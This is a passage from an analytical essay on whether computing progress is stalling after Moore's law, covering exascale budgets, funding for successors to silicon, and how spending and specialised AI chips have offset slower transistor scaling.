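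If Aurora had been on time, exascale would have arrived about a year before Frontier, so Intel's failures explain at most one year of exascale's three-year delay relative to the old trend. Only that part of the delay came directly from trouble shrinking transistors. TSMC was producing comparable nodes at the time, so the trouble was specific to Intel and not a physical limit on silicon.

### Budgets

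Morgan argues that supercomputing has fallen behind Moore's law mainly for lack of money, calling it "a budgetary thing much more than it is a technology thing". His evidence is a chart of TOP500 performance against the trend, which shows the size of the gap but not whether money or technology caused it. In 2019 his own publication had blamed budgets and technology equally.

The cost of the American programme is better evidence. Simon estimated in 2013 that a complete exascale programme would take an extra $300 million to $400 million a year for ten years, or $3 billion to $4 billion in total. He complained to Bashor that Congress was not providing enough. By 2020 the Department of Energy planned to spend $1.8 billion on hardware and $1.8 billion on software, according to Data Center Knowledge. This was about what Simon had asked for, and the first machine followed within two years.

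LineShine also supports Morgan's argument. It scores 21.5% higher than El Capitan on Linpack but uses about 42% more electricity, which makes it about 15% less efficient. China took first place by running a larger machine, which any owner with enough money and a big enough power supply could have done. Morgan makes a similar point about Chinese machines built only from ordinary processors, which he says are limited in practice by space and power.

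The power and budget arguments overlap, because the limit of 20 to 30 megawatts was largely a decision about cost. An exascale machine with Fugaku's technology would have been expensive but possible. It would have drawn 38 megawatts more than the upper limit. At $1 million per megawatt per year, that would have added about $38 million to the annual electricity bill, roughly a tenth of what Simon's programme would have cost each year. The owner would also have had to buy the equivalent of 2.4 Fugakus, and a building and power supply large enough for them.

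Efficiency largely determined what an exascale machine would cost in any given year, and budgets determined how soon somebody would pay for one. Before about 2015, power explains the delay better than budgets do, since at Titan's efficiency the electricity alone would have cost more each year than Simon's whole programme. By 2020 the decision to build one was mostly financial. Today an exascale machine as efficient as KAIROS would draw 14 megawatts, half of what Fugaku uses, so electricity no longer explains why there are only five exascale machines on the list.

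## Whether a successor to silicon will be funded in time

No replacement for silicon transistors is likely to add noticeably to the world's computing power before 2030. Research on replacements got little money in the years when it would have made a difference. Governments and investors now spend billions of dollars on new kinds of computing, but much of that goes to quantum computers, which cannot replace silicon for ordinary arithmetic. The devices that might replace it have about as many transistors as silicon chips had in the 1970s.

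The Washington think tank ITIF (2013) expected silicon to reach its limits possibly as soon as 2020, mainly because of heat. It thought that without significant investment in research, Moore's law would probably stop before a successor was available at commercial scale. Economists and other researchers have since tried to explain why that investment might not come.

### Chip sales and the next factory

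In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, the economists Thompson and Spanuth (2021) describe a cycle that financed chips for decades. Better processors attracted more buyers, whose spending paid for the next improvement. The cycle can also reverse. Processor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year at its peak but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. When progress is slow, people keep their computers for longer, and customers with suitable work switch to specialised chips. At the old pace, a specialised chip that doubled performance paid off only at a volume of about a million chips, but at the slower pace 81,000 were enough. Each lost customer leaves less money for improving general-purpose processors, which then improve even more slowly.

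Rising costs make the funding problem worse. By Thompson and Spanuth's figures, the cost of staying at the leading edge rose 13% a year while the chip market grew 5% a year. At those rates, the cost doubles relative to sales about every nine years. Manufacturers coped by gaining market share as rivals dropped out. The number of companies with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to 4 in 2014–2016, so the average survivor's share grew by about 14% a year. With four companies left, that cannot go on for long. If the same trends continued, the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032.

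There are still three in late 2026 because chip sales grew much faster than 5% a year. They rose from $343 billion in 2016 to about $790 billion in 2025, or nearly 10% a year. The cost of the same factory capacity rose 10% to 11% a year between TSMC's N5 and N2 nodes, by Bajarin's estimates, so costs have grown only slightly faster than sales.

Specialised chips also damaged the cycle less than has been argued, because they come from the same factories. Customers who moved from Intel's processors to Nvidia's accelerators took their money away from Intel, but they still pay for better silicon at TSMC.

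A successor to silicon has no sales to fund its development until it is better than silicon at something, and each year of healthy silicon sales raises the standard it has to meet. Thompson and Spanuth expected the more promising alternatives to need significantly more funding before they could reach the market.

### Why companies underfund new devices

*Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017), a Carnegie Mellon University dissertation, examines how the chip industry organised its research. In the 1990s chipmakers all needed a smaller silicon transistor next, and they had a shared roadmap for when they would need it. They could therefore split the cost of developing it. One consortium, the Semiconductor Research Corporation, funded university research, and another, SEMATECH, worked on manufacturing.

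This arrangement weakened because fewer companies remained at the leading edge to benefit from shared research, and because customers' needs diverged. Google, for example, claimed hundredfold gains on some measures from an AI chip made with older manufacturing technology, so it had little reason to help pay for a new transistor. The research consortium had been losing members since the 1990s, SEMATECH stopped operating independently in 2015, and the industry gave up its roadmap. Venture capital did not fill the gap. Investors backed 36 chip companies in the five years from 2007 to 2011, compared with 44 in 2003 alone.

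In 2005 the industry set up one programme to find a new kind of switch, the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative. According to Khan, its funding averaged about $20 million a year, and it had not found a successor by 2017. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran its own programmes on successors to CMOS, but most ended by 2008. A wider federal initiative in nanoelectronics averaged $86 million a year in funding from 2010.

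It is hard to tell whether the industry's programme failed for lack of money. Its founders had concluded that any switch that works by moving electric charge would run into the same heat limits as silicon, so they were looking for devices based on different physics. Perhaps no such device was within reach at any budget. Chipmakers do finance long projects when they know what they want. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC together put about €3.9 billion into shares of ASML, which makes lithography machines, and promised it a further €1.4 billion for research. But they were paying for late-stage engineering on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which by then had a known purpose and assured customers. Their investment is not evidence that they would fund an early search for a new device.

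Scientific American's *The Billion-Dollar Race to Reinvent the Computer Chip* is more optimistic. It reports that chipmakers were already spending billions on novel computing while Intel worked on the successor to its 14-nanometre transistors. If so, little of that spending has produced anything customers can buy in place of silicon logic.

In MIT Technology Review's *Moore's Law Is Dead. Now What?* (2016), the economist Neil Thompson calls Moore's law a "coordination device". Software companies could plan for processors due two years later, and Intel could count on software that needed them. A new kind of device would need factories, design tools and software all at once, and nobody wants to pay for any of these before the others exist. TSMC now provides some of this coordination by publishing dates and performance targets years ahead, but its targets are for silicon.

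The best economic argument for public money is that a chipmaker keeps only a small part of the value of a better chip. *Semiconductors after Moore's Law* (Thompson, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that one year of improvement in semiconductors is worth $600 billion to $1 trillion to the US economy over the long run. It concludes that spending $10 billion on the late development of a successor would be worthwhile even if the chance of success were 10% or lower. If the device were worth $1 trillion, a 10% chance of success would give an expected benefit of $100 billion. A company that kept 5% of that value would expect only $5 billion, so it would have good reason not to spend the $10 billion.

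That calculation shows what a successor would be worth, but it cannot show that funding would produce one, because Thompson and colleagues had to assume the probabilities of success. They found that most of the cost comes late, when a device has to become manufacturable, so they recommend spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars early on each promising technology.

Governments have paid for chip research before, usually when a rival was ahead. According to Defense Media Network, DARPA helped fund SEMATECH after Japan took the lead in chip production in the late 1980s. In 2017 Khan saw no comparable rival in new devices and thought government agencies therefore lacked a clear reason to act. By 2023, according to Thompson and colleagues, China was publishing more research on successors to CMOS than the United States.

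### From laboratory to factory

Shalf's estimate that a new transistor takes ten years to reach production is based on the history of the FinFET. The FinFET's lag depends heavily on which demonstration one counts from.

| Technology | First demonstration | Demonstration close to the final product | Volume production | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinFET transistor | 1989, Hitachi | About 1999, Berkeley | 2011, Intel | 22, or 12 |
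| EUV lithography | 1986, NTT | 2006, ASML's first test machines | 2019, TSMC | 33, or 13 |
| Gate-all-around transistor | 1988, Toshiba | 2017, IBM and partners | 2022, Samsung | 34, or 5 |

Reaching a product takes about ten years on average from a demonstration that already resembles it, but it took 22 to 34 years from the first proof that the idea works.

Gate-all-around transistors made the last step quickly because they reuse most of the materials and equipment for FinFETs. EUV was slow even with rich backers. Khan describes a delay of about a decade, during which chipmakers had to print each fine layer in two or four steps with older machines. All three technologies improved silicon chips and had customers waiting. Switching to a device made from a new material would mean replacing more of the factory, so the shorter lags in the table are probably optimistic for such a device.

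Shalf allowed for one to two decades of sustained research. His long-term target was one attojoule (10^−18 joules) per operation, a millionth of what chips used in 2020.

### Carbon nanotubes and two-dimensional materials

Two candidates, carbon nanotubes and two-dimensional materials, would keep the transistor and change only its material. A carbon nanotube is a rolled-up sheet of carbon atoms about a nanometre wide. Two-dimensional materials, such as molybdenum disulphide, form sheets three atoms thick. In both, the channel is so thin that the gate can control the current well even when the transistor is very short. A chip made from either would calculate exactly as a silicon chip does, so it could in principle run existing software.

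In 2019 a team at MIT built a 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 carbon nanotube transistors. The difficulty is making the nanotubes pure enough, because some conduct like metal wires and never switch off. The MIT team designed its circuits to tolerate about one such tube in 10,000. At that rate, a chip with 80 billion transistors, like Nvidia's H100, would have about 8 million leaky transistors even if each transistor used only one nanotube.

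Nanotubes have come closest to factory production as an extra layer on top of silicon. In December 2025, researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and other universities presented a chip made by the American manufacturer SkyWater, with memory and nanotube transistors stacked above ordinary silicon circuits. In early tests it performed about four times as well as a comparable flat chip. The gain came mostly from putting memory next to logic, and the chip still relied on the silicon circuits underneath. The 2023 Stanford Emerging Technology Review considered such additions promising because manufacturers can fit them into existing processes at low extra cost.

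In April 2025, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a 32-bit processor with 5,900 transistors made of molybdenum disulphide, a two-dimensional material. Intel's 8085 of 1976 had about 6,500 transistors. The Fudan chip ran at about one kilohertz and handled one bit at a time, so it could add roughly 30 pairs of 32-bit numbers per second. A few weeks later, a group at Penn State described a simpler computer that combined two different two-dimensional materials and reached 25 kilohertz.

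An earlier processor of this kind, made in Vienna in 2017, had 115 transistors, so the transistor count grew by about 64% a year. At that rate, it would take another 33 years to match the H100's count. Progress should speed up if a large manufacturer takes up the work, because most of the tools for making billions of small devices already exist. But engineers still have to grow the sheets over whole wafers with few defects and connect metal wires to them without adding too much resistance.

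Even if either material succeeded, ordinary transistors made from it would still hold electrons back with an energy barrier, so the 60-millivolt limit would still apply. Supply voltages could fall somewhat, but Dennard scaling would not return.

### Superconductors and light

Superconducting logic uses Josephson junctions, in which a thin barrier separates two superconductors. A junction switches by letting through a tiny pulse of magnetic flux of fixed size, about 2 × 10^−15 webers. With a typical current of a tenth of a milliampere, each switch takes

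10^−4 × 2 × 10^−15 = 2 × 10^−19 joules

It can switch within a few picoseconds, and superconducting wires carry the pulses with almost no loss.

These superconducting circuits have to stay at about 4 kelvin. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 watts to remove one watt of heat at that temperature, and real ones need several hundred. Without counting cooling, each switch uses about as much energy as Epoch AI's researchers thought a fully optimised silicon switch could reach. With cooling included, the circuits could therefore use less energy than today's chips but more than fully optimised silicon, unless their wires saved enough to make up the difference. Some slower superconducting designs use less than a hundredth of the energy per switch. Around 2020, a team at Yokohama National University used such a design to build a small processor with more than 20,000 junctions.

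The start-up Snowcap Compute raised $23 million in June 2025 to build AI chips from superconducting logic. It promised 25 times the performance per watt of the best current chips, even counting the power used for cooling, and planned a first basic chip for the end of 2026. One obstacle is that a superconducting chip can store very little data, because its junctions and their loops are far larger than transistors.

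Photonic processors calculate with light. Dimming a beam multiplies its brightness by a chosen number, and a detector that collects several beams adds them up. This suits the matrix arithmetic in neural networks. In April 2025 the American company Lightmatter reported a processor that did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. That is 8 × 10^11 operations per joule, a little over half the efficiency of the H100, which was then three years old.

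Most of that energy goes into the electronics that convert numbers from digital signals to light and back. Light beams pass through each other without interacting, so light makes a poor switch and is hard to store. Its wavelength also means optical parts must be at least about a micrometre in size, while transistors in TSMC's N2 process are about 57 nanometres apart. A photonic chip can therefore multiply matrices for a silicon computer but cannot replace it.

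Light is much better at carrying data. Shalf compares a copper connection, which carries 54 gigabits per second, with an optical fibre that carries 1 to 10 terabits per second by using many colours at once. He calls this an advantage of five orders of magnitude, but his figures give a factor of about 20 to 190. That is still a large advantage for data movement, which uses much of the energy in a big machine.

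### Reversible, neuromorphic and quantum computing

Reversible computing is a way of using transistors, including silicon ones, without throwing away the energy stored in each bit. An ordinary chip charges a wire quickly and then lets the charge drain away as heat. A reversible chip charges it slowly and then recovers most of the energy. If a circuit with resistance R and capacitance C takes a time T to charge, much longer than R × C, the energy it loses is about

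C × V² × (R × C / T)

Charging ten times more slowly cuts the loss to a tenth, but the chip then does a tenth as many operations per second. To get the speed back, the designer needs ten times as many transistors. That trade is much less attractive now that transistors no longer get cheaper every two years. Leakage sets a further limit, since more transistors leak for longer during each operation.

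The British start-up Vaire reported in 2025 that its first test chip cut the energy used in a simple array of capacitors by a factor of about 1.8. The company hopes for a factor of 4,000 within 10 to 15 years.

Neuromorphic chips imitate the way neurons communicate. Their circuits send short pulses only when something changes and otherwise stay idle, and each artificial neuron has memory beside it. In August 2025 Zhejiang University in China presented Darwin Monkey, a machine that has 960 such chips and more than two billion artificial neurons and draws about 2,000 watts. Such machines save energy when few neurons are active at once, but they lose that advantage on dense arithmetic, where every number takes part in the calculation. They are also a poor fit for work that needs exact, reproducible results. Because they use ordinary silicon transistors, they depend on the same factories as conventional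 chips.

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing n entangled qubits takes 2^n numbers, and a quantum algorithm makes the wrong answers cancel out. This works for certain problems, such as simulating molecules or factoring large numbers. In October 2025 Google reported running one physics calculation on its Willow chip 13,000 times faster than a leading supercomputer. Quantinuum's Helios machine, released the next month, has 98 qubits and makes about one error in every 1,300 two-qubit operations.

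Neither result helps with general arithmetic. A quantum computer has no advantage in adding two numbers, and with error correction it would add them millions of times more slowly than a silicon chip. It could finish some calculations that no exascale machine could, but it would not add to the FLOP/s counted in forecasts of exascale or brain-scale computing.

### Where the money goes

DARPA's Electronics Resurgence Initiative was the main American answer to the end of Moore's law. DARPA (2018) describes it as a five-year investment of more than $1.5 billion. According to Nano Magazine's *$1.5 billion U.S. program aims to spur new types of computer chips*, it began with $75 million in grants and was to grow to $300 million a year. MIT Technology Review's *DARPA has an ambitious $1.5 billion plan to reinvent electronics* (2018) reports that this was about four times what DARPA usually spent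 on hardware.

AIwire's *DARPA Effort Pushes Beyond Moore's Law* (2018) quotes William Chappell, who ran the DARPA office responsible for the programme, as saying the agency was paying for work "beyond what any one corporate partner would want to do", which is close to Khan's diagnosis. Erica Fuchs, one of Khan's supervisors, praised the programme but told MIT Technology Review that American support for electronics research as a whole was "easily an order of magnitude below" what was needed.

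Only part of the $1.5 billion went towards a successor to silicon. Other projects aimed to automate chip design or to build chips that can reconfigure themselves for different tasks. SkyWater's stacked nanotube chip grew out of an effort that DARPA funded under this programme about seven years earlier. Public money got a new device from a university into a commercial factory, though only as a prototype.

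DARPA has since moved closer to silicon. Its page *What is ERI?* describes manufacturing in the United States and the stacking of different chips as central to the programme's second phase. In 2024 the Pentagon also took charge of a separate programme twice the size of the whole research initiative. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) reports that this programme will produce advanced chips for the military.

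| Money for | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nanoelectronics Research Initiative | About $20 million a year | 2005–2017 |
| US federal nanoelectronics initiative | About $86 million a year | From 2010 |
| Electronics Resurgence Initiative | $1.5 billion | Five years from 2017 |
| US military chip production | $3 billion | From 2024 |
| US CHIPS Act awards for quantum computing | $1.8 billion | September–November 2026 |
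| One silicon factory, 50,000 wafers a month at N2 or A16 | $28–30 billion | Construction and equipment |
| TSMC's planned capital spending | $52–56 billion | 2026 |

The quantum awards are the largest recent commitment. Hsiao's *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commerce Department signed contracts for up to $375 million with the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and up to $100 million each with four quantum computing companies, taking ownership stakes in return. A week later, IBM (2026) announced $1 billion for its own quantum chip factory. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026) describes an award of up to $38 million to a company that builds qubits in silicon. In less than three months, the Commerce Department committed more to quantum computing than DARPA had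 planned to spend on all its post-Moore electronics in five years.

Khan had noticed the same preference earlier. In the decade after 2005, DARPA cut its funding for successors to CMOS and moved money towards quantum computing, which is useful for breaking codes.

Funding for a general-purpose successor comes in smaller amounts. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has awarded $42.4 million in grants to projects that include circuits with low-dimensional materials and logic that uses magnetic waves. In September 2026 NSF started a programme called ELEGANT to develop low-dimensional semiconductors, which include nanotubes and two-dimensional sheets, until industry can make a "credible, evidence-based commitment" to using them.

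The hardest stage to finance is between a laboratory device and a production line. *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center*, from the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, lists the obstacles as limited access to prototyping lines, expensive equipment and scarce capital. Congress had created the centre to provide the access, equipment and capital. In August 2025 the Commerce Department took back as much as $7.4 billion that it had set aside for the organisation running the centre.

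Private investors also favor quantum computing. In September 2025, the quantum companies PsiQuantum and Quantinuum raised $1 billion and $600 million respectively. Snowcap's $23 million is about 1% of that total.

### Whether AI demand helps or hinders

AI has made investors more willing to back unusual hardware. Shalf explained in 2020 that a fast-growing market attracts capital even while it is small, because newcomers can grow with it instead of taking customers from competitors. In December 2025 Unconventional AI, then only months old, raised $475 million to develop computers that work more like physical or biological systems. That is about as much as the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative would have received in 24 years. AI also lowers the technical standard newcomers must meet, since neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic and repeat the same few operations.

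But most of the money AI brings to chips goes into silicon, because buyers want capacity next year. In 2026 alone, TSMC plans to spend about 35 times the entire budget of DARPA's initiative. Investment in photonics is also being drawn towards supporting silicon. In December 2025, the chip company Marvell agreed to pay $3.25 billion for Celestial AI, whose optical links connect silicon processors to each other and to memory. Lightmatter also now sells mainly optical links.

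Silicon also keeps improving while its rivals develop. GPU efficiency has grown by about 29% a year, or nearly 13-fold in ten years. At that rate, a new device that is ten times as efficient as today's GPUs but takes ten years to reach production would be slightly less efficient than the GPUs available by then. If silicon improved by only 10% a year, roughly what new nodes now contribute, it would gain 2.6-fold over the same period, and the new device would be nearly four times as efficient. Successors therefore have their best chance if silicon stalls, and fewer people will need them as long as AI money keeps silicon improving.

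AI has probably increased the amount of money for alternatives to silicon while reducing their share of the total. The amount matters for research, but the share matters more for factories, since a new device has to compete with silicon for engineers, equipment and customers.

### What could arrive before 2030

Customers need about two years to get from the design kit to the first chips, even for an ordinary silicon node such as TSMC's A14. For a new kind of transistor to contribute to computing power by the end of 2029, its design kit would have to be ready by about the end of 2027, with a factory already under construction. The next full nodes that TSMC, Intel and Samsung have announced, up to 2029, all use silicon.

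More money today could not bring a successor to silicon much sooner. ASML's €1.4 billion research fund came 26 years after the first demonstration of EUV, and volume production still took another seven. Automation might speed up the earlier stages. In August 2026, NSF announced $400 million for 20 teams building laboratories that run experiments by themselves, including a nanofabrication facility that an AI system would operate, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Joins NSF's $400M AI Nanofabrication Initiative* (2026). Faster experiments could help researchers choose a material sooner, but they would do less to shorten the years it takes to build a factory and get enough working chips out of it.

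The third claim in the argument for a stall is right that no successor to silicon is ready, but the slow investment it cites is only part of the reason. The industry's main programme for finding a new switch received about $20 million a year when silicon's limits were already in sight, and a larger effort in 2005 might have brought nanotubes or two-dimensional materials forward by some years. But EUV lithography took three decades even with strong support, and nobody knew in 2005 which device to fund.

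Photonic links are the only technology in this group that could make a measurable difference by 2030, and they would supplement silicon. Nvidia says that network switches with built-in optics use 3.5 times less power than older ones. If a data centre spends a tenth of its power on its network, and the whole network improved by that factor, the same power supply could run about 8% more processors. That gain would be useful, but it equals less than four months of improvement in GPU efficiency at its past rate of 29% a year.

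If a transistor made from another material reached the market ten years after Fudan's 2025 processor, it would arrive in 2035. That date is optimistic, because the Fudan chip is much further from being a product than Berkeley's FinFET was in about 1999 or the gate-all-around transistor from IBM and its partners was in 2017.

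## Whether spending and specialised chips make up for slower scaling

In AI, spending and specialised chips have so far more than made up for slower scaling. The largest AI computers became 2.5 times faster every year from 2019 to early 2025, while the density of logic circuits has grown by about 13% a year since 2020. Most of the difference came from higher spending. Much of the rest came from lower precision and from circuits built for one kind of arithmetic, and those gains will be hard to repeat.

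### From the P100 to Rubin

The speed of an AI chip is the product of four quantities:

operations per second = (transistors per mm²) × (mm² of silicon) × (operations per second per transistor, at a fixed precision) × (gain from lower precision)

For a whole machine, multiply by the number of chips.

Nvidia's P100, released in 2016, performs 21.2 × 10^12 16-bit operations per second, according to *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) by Dally, the company's chief scientist. Nvidia's Rubin, which Epoch AI reports has recently started shipping, performs 50 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second. That is about 2,360 times as many, or growth of 2.17 times a year for ten years. The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon. Rubin has 336 billion on two pieces of silicon, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

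| Factor | P100, 2016 | Rubin, 2026 | Gain | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transistors | 25 million per mm² | About 200 million per mm² | 8.1× | 27% |
| More silicon per package | 610 mm² | About 1,650 mm² | 2.7× | 13% |
| Lower precision | 16 bits | 4 bits | 4× | 18% |
| More work per transistor | | | 27× | 42% |
| All four | 21.2 × 10^12 | 50 × 10^15 | 2,360× | 100% |

The factors multiply, so the last column compares their logarithms. The 4× for precision comes from the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. The 27× is what remains after dividing out the other three factors. It includes gains from faster clocks and from skipping or compressing zeros, but probably comes mostly from tensor cores, the circuits for matrix arithmetic.

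Comparing Nvidia's V100 with its predecessor, the P100, gives some idea of how much tensor cores matter. The V100, released in 2017, was the first Nvidia chip to have them. It performed 5.9 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the P100, using a third more silicon and a slightly improved version of the same manufacturing process. Per unit of silicon, the gain was about 4.4× in one generation.

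Tensor cores save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. In Dally's figures, which are for an old 45-nanometre process, a simple multiply-and-add uses 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic and about 30 for fetching the instruction and the numbers, so only 5% of the energy goes into arithmetic. A tensor-core instruction multiplies small matrices, which raises that share to 82%.

Dally's estimate of the contribution from smaller transistors is lower than the table's. He splits a 5,000-fold gain between the K20X of 2012 and the B200 of 2024 into about 32× from number formats, 12.5× from more complex instructions, 3× from better manufacturing, 2× from skipping zeros and 2× from using two pieces of silicon. On a logarithmic scale, manufacturing then accounts for about 13% of the gain. Heat is probably one reason for the difference, since a chip with eight times as many transistors cannot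 run them all at full speed on the same power. Dally also works for a company that designs chips and pays others to make them, so he has some incentive to credit design. Smaller transistors seem to have contributed between an eighth and a quarter of the gain.

Part of the improvement comes from buying a larger package and using more electricity, so the buyer's gain in value is smaller than the gain in performance. If Rubin draws about 2,000 watts, compared with the P100's 300, operations per joule have risen about 350-fold, and the remaining factor of nearly seven comes from using more power.

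Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the P100 cost $5,700 at release and the H100 of 2022 cost $34,000, but that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar. None of this gain came from cheaper transistors, since a dollar bought about 2.7 million transistors in a P100 and 2.4 million in an H100. The 17-fold figure appears to compare 16-bit arithmetic on the older chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the newer one. At 16 bits on both, the gain is about eightfold, or 41% a year. Since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years, or 32% a year.

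### Bigger machines and bigger budgets

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025. They included machines that used AI chips and were at least 1% as fast as the fastest one when they started running. They calculated growth rates from the 57 machines that were among the world's ten fastest when they started running.

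| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits | 2.5× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Speed per chip | 1.6× |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9× |
| Power | 2.0× |
| Speed per watt | 1.34× |

The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Owners reported the power of 15% of the machines. Pilz and colleagues estimated most costs from chip prices, and those estimates could be off by a factor of three. The broad pattern is too strong for these errors to account for it.

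If speed grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and cost by a factor of 1.9, speed per dollar grows by 32% a year, the same rate that Epoch AI found for individual chips. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending explains about 70% of the growth in speed, and higher speed per dollar explains about 30%.

In the dataset, Frontier (the first official exascale computer) cost about $600 million and has a 16-bit speed of 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Colossus, which the AI company xAI had expanded to 200,000 chips by March 2025, cost about $7 billion and reaches 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so it is 14 times as fast for 12 times the money. National laboratories get large discounts, so the comparison somewhat favours Frontier, but Colossus is faster mainly because xAI spent more.

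Companies also replaced governments as the main buyers. The companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The leading company machines became 2.7 times faster each year, while the leading public ones became 1.9 times faster.

Growth since then has been faster than the trend. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated that trend and projected that the leading machine would equal 500,000 H100s in June 2026. By the end of May 2026, the largest site equalled 760,000, and Epoch AI found that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

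| Date | Largest AI data centre | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| December 2025 | Amazon's New Carlisle site, for Anthropic | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta's Prometheus | 760,000 |
| Late 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

The figure for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's directory of data centres, which lists its computing equipment at 1,246 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and ranks New Carlisle first at 1,037. By either source, at least one site has passed one gigawatt. Pilz and colleagues knew of none that large in early 2025, and their extrapolation did not reach one gigawatt until June 2027. The comparison slightly favours the newer sites, because Epoch AI counts all the buildings on a campus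 even if they are not linked into one machine.

The world's total AI computing capacity has grown at about the same pace. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. It has passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

Growth in total computing capacity will probably slow, because growth in the amount added each year already has. Additions grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If they continue at that rate, growth in the total has to fall towards it, which would still double capacity every nine months.

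These figures are peak ratings, and useful work can grow faster or slower than they do. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates how much work the world's chips could do when running AI agents, accounting for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold.

### Converting AI exaflops into TOP500 exaflops

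Nvidia advertises a single rack of 72 B200 chips as having 1.4 "exaflops", while the Frontier supercomputer needed a hall of equipment to pass one exaflop/s. Both figures are correct, but they cover different operations. Nvidia's is for 4-bit operations and includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Frontier's, from the TOP500 list, includes only 64-bit operations completed while running Linpack.

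Microsoft's Eagle, a cluster of H100s, allows a rough conversion because its speed is known on both scales. By the figures in Pilz and colleagues, it reached 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s on Linpack and has a peak of 2.9 × 10^19 8-bit operations per second, a ratio of 52. To convert the rack:

1. Remove the skipped multiplications, which halves 1.4 exaflops to 0.7.
2. Go from 4 bits to 8, which halves it again to 0.35.
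3. Divide by 52, which gives about 0.007 exaflop/s on Linpack.

On this estimate, an exascale machine would take nearly 150 such racks. The true number is higher, because Nvidia rates the rack at about 0.003 exaflop/s in double precision.

The ratio of 8-bit speed to Linpack speed varies between machines. It is about 10 for Fugaku, which has no AI chips, about 52 for Eagle, and far higher for Nvidia's recent chips. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so Colossus 2 would reach about 3 × 10^21, which is three times the number that defines zettascale. At Eagle's ratio, the site would score 57 exaflop/s on Linpack, 26 times as much as LineShine, the leader of the TOP500. But the B300, which now makes up most of the computing capacity that Nvidia sells, performs only about 1.3 × 10^12 double-precision operations per second. If Colossus 2 consisted entirely of B300s, it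 would fall short of one exaflop/s.

Converting a scientific machine's speed to low precision is more reliable than the reverse, because scientific machines can do low-precision arithmetic too. El Capitan, the fastest American computer on the TOP500, has 22% of the 16-bit speed that Colossus had in March 2025. This is equal to the speed of about 44,000 H100s, or 3% of the speed of Colossus 2.

Specialised chips have therefore made up for slower scaling only in the arithmetic they specialise in. The B300 offers little to a climate scientist who needs 64-bit (double-precision) arithmetic, and Nvidia has chosen to provide less 64-bit performance than it did a few years ago. The evidence supports predictions of a stall much better for double precision than for computing in general.

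### Gains that come only once

Shalf and Veedrac both thought that the move to specialised chips would give a one-time gain. The same objection applies to lower precision, because chips cannot keep halving the number of bits. Going from 4 bits to 1 would give at most another factor of four, even if neural networks could tolerate 1-bit numbers. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains were gone by 2025 and sees little or no room for more below 4 bits.

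Dally's figures suggest that there is little room for further gains from tensor cores either. Fetching instructions and numbers adds only 16% to 22% to the energy used by the arithmetic, so eliminating it would improve efficiency by at most that much.

The best reply is that Nvidia has found another one-time gain every couple of years: tensor cores in 2017, hardware that skips zeros in 2020, 8-bit floating-point arithmetic in 2022, and 4-bit floating-point arithmetic and double-sized packages in 2024. Dally expects efficiency to improve another tenfold from skipping more zeros, using better number formats and moving data less. That would sustain the pace of improvement from the P100 to Rubin for about three years, or a pace of 32% a year for about eight.

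A small research chip that Dally describes shows that such a gain is possible. Made in TSMC's 5-nanometre process, it performs 95.6 × 10^12 4-bit operations per joule, about ten times as many as a B200, when it runs at 0.46 volts and half of the input numbers are zero. That voltage is near the bottom of its range, and the chip runs slowly at low voltage. Its clock speed ranges from 152 to 1,760 megahertz. To match the chip's full-speed output at this efficiency, a designer would need perhaps ten times as much silicon, which made more economic sense when transistors were still getting cheaper.

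*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) argues that after Moore's law the most promising gains will come from software, algorithms and processor design. Its best-known example is a program that multiplies two large matrices, run on the same computer throughout. Rewriting it from Python, a convenient but slow language, in C made it 47 times faster. Also dividing the work among processor cores and fitting it to the chip's memory and special instructions made it 62,806 times faster than the original, as Mytton recounts in *Paper notes*.

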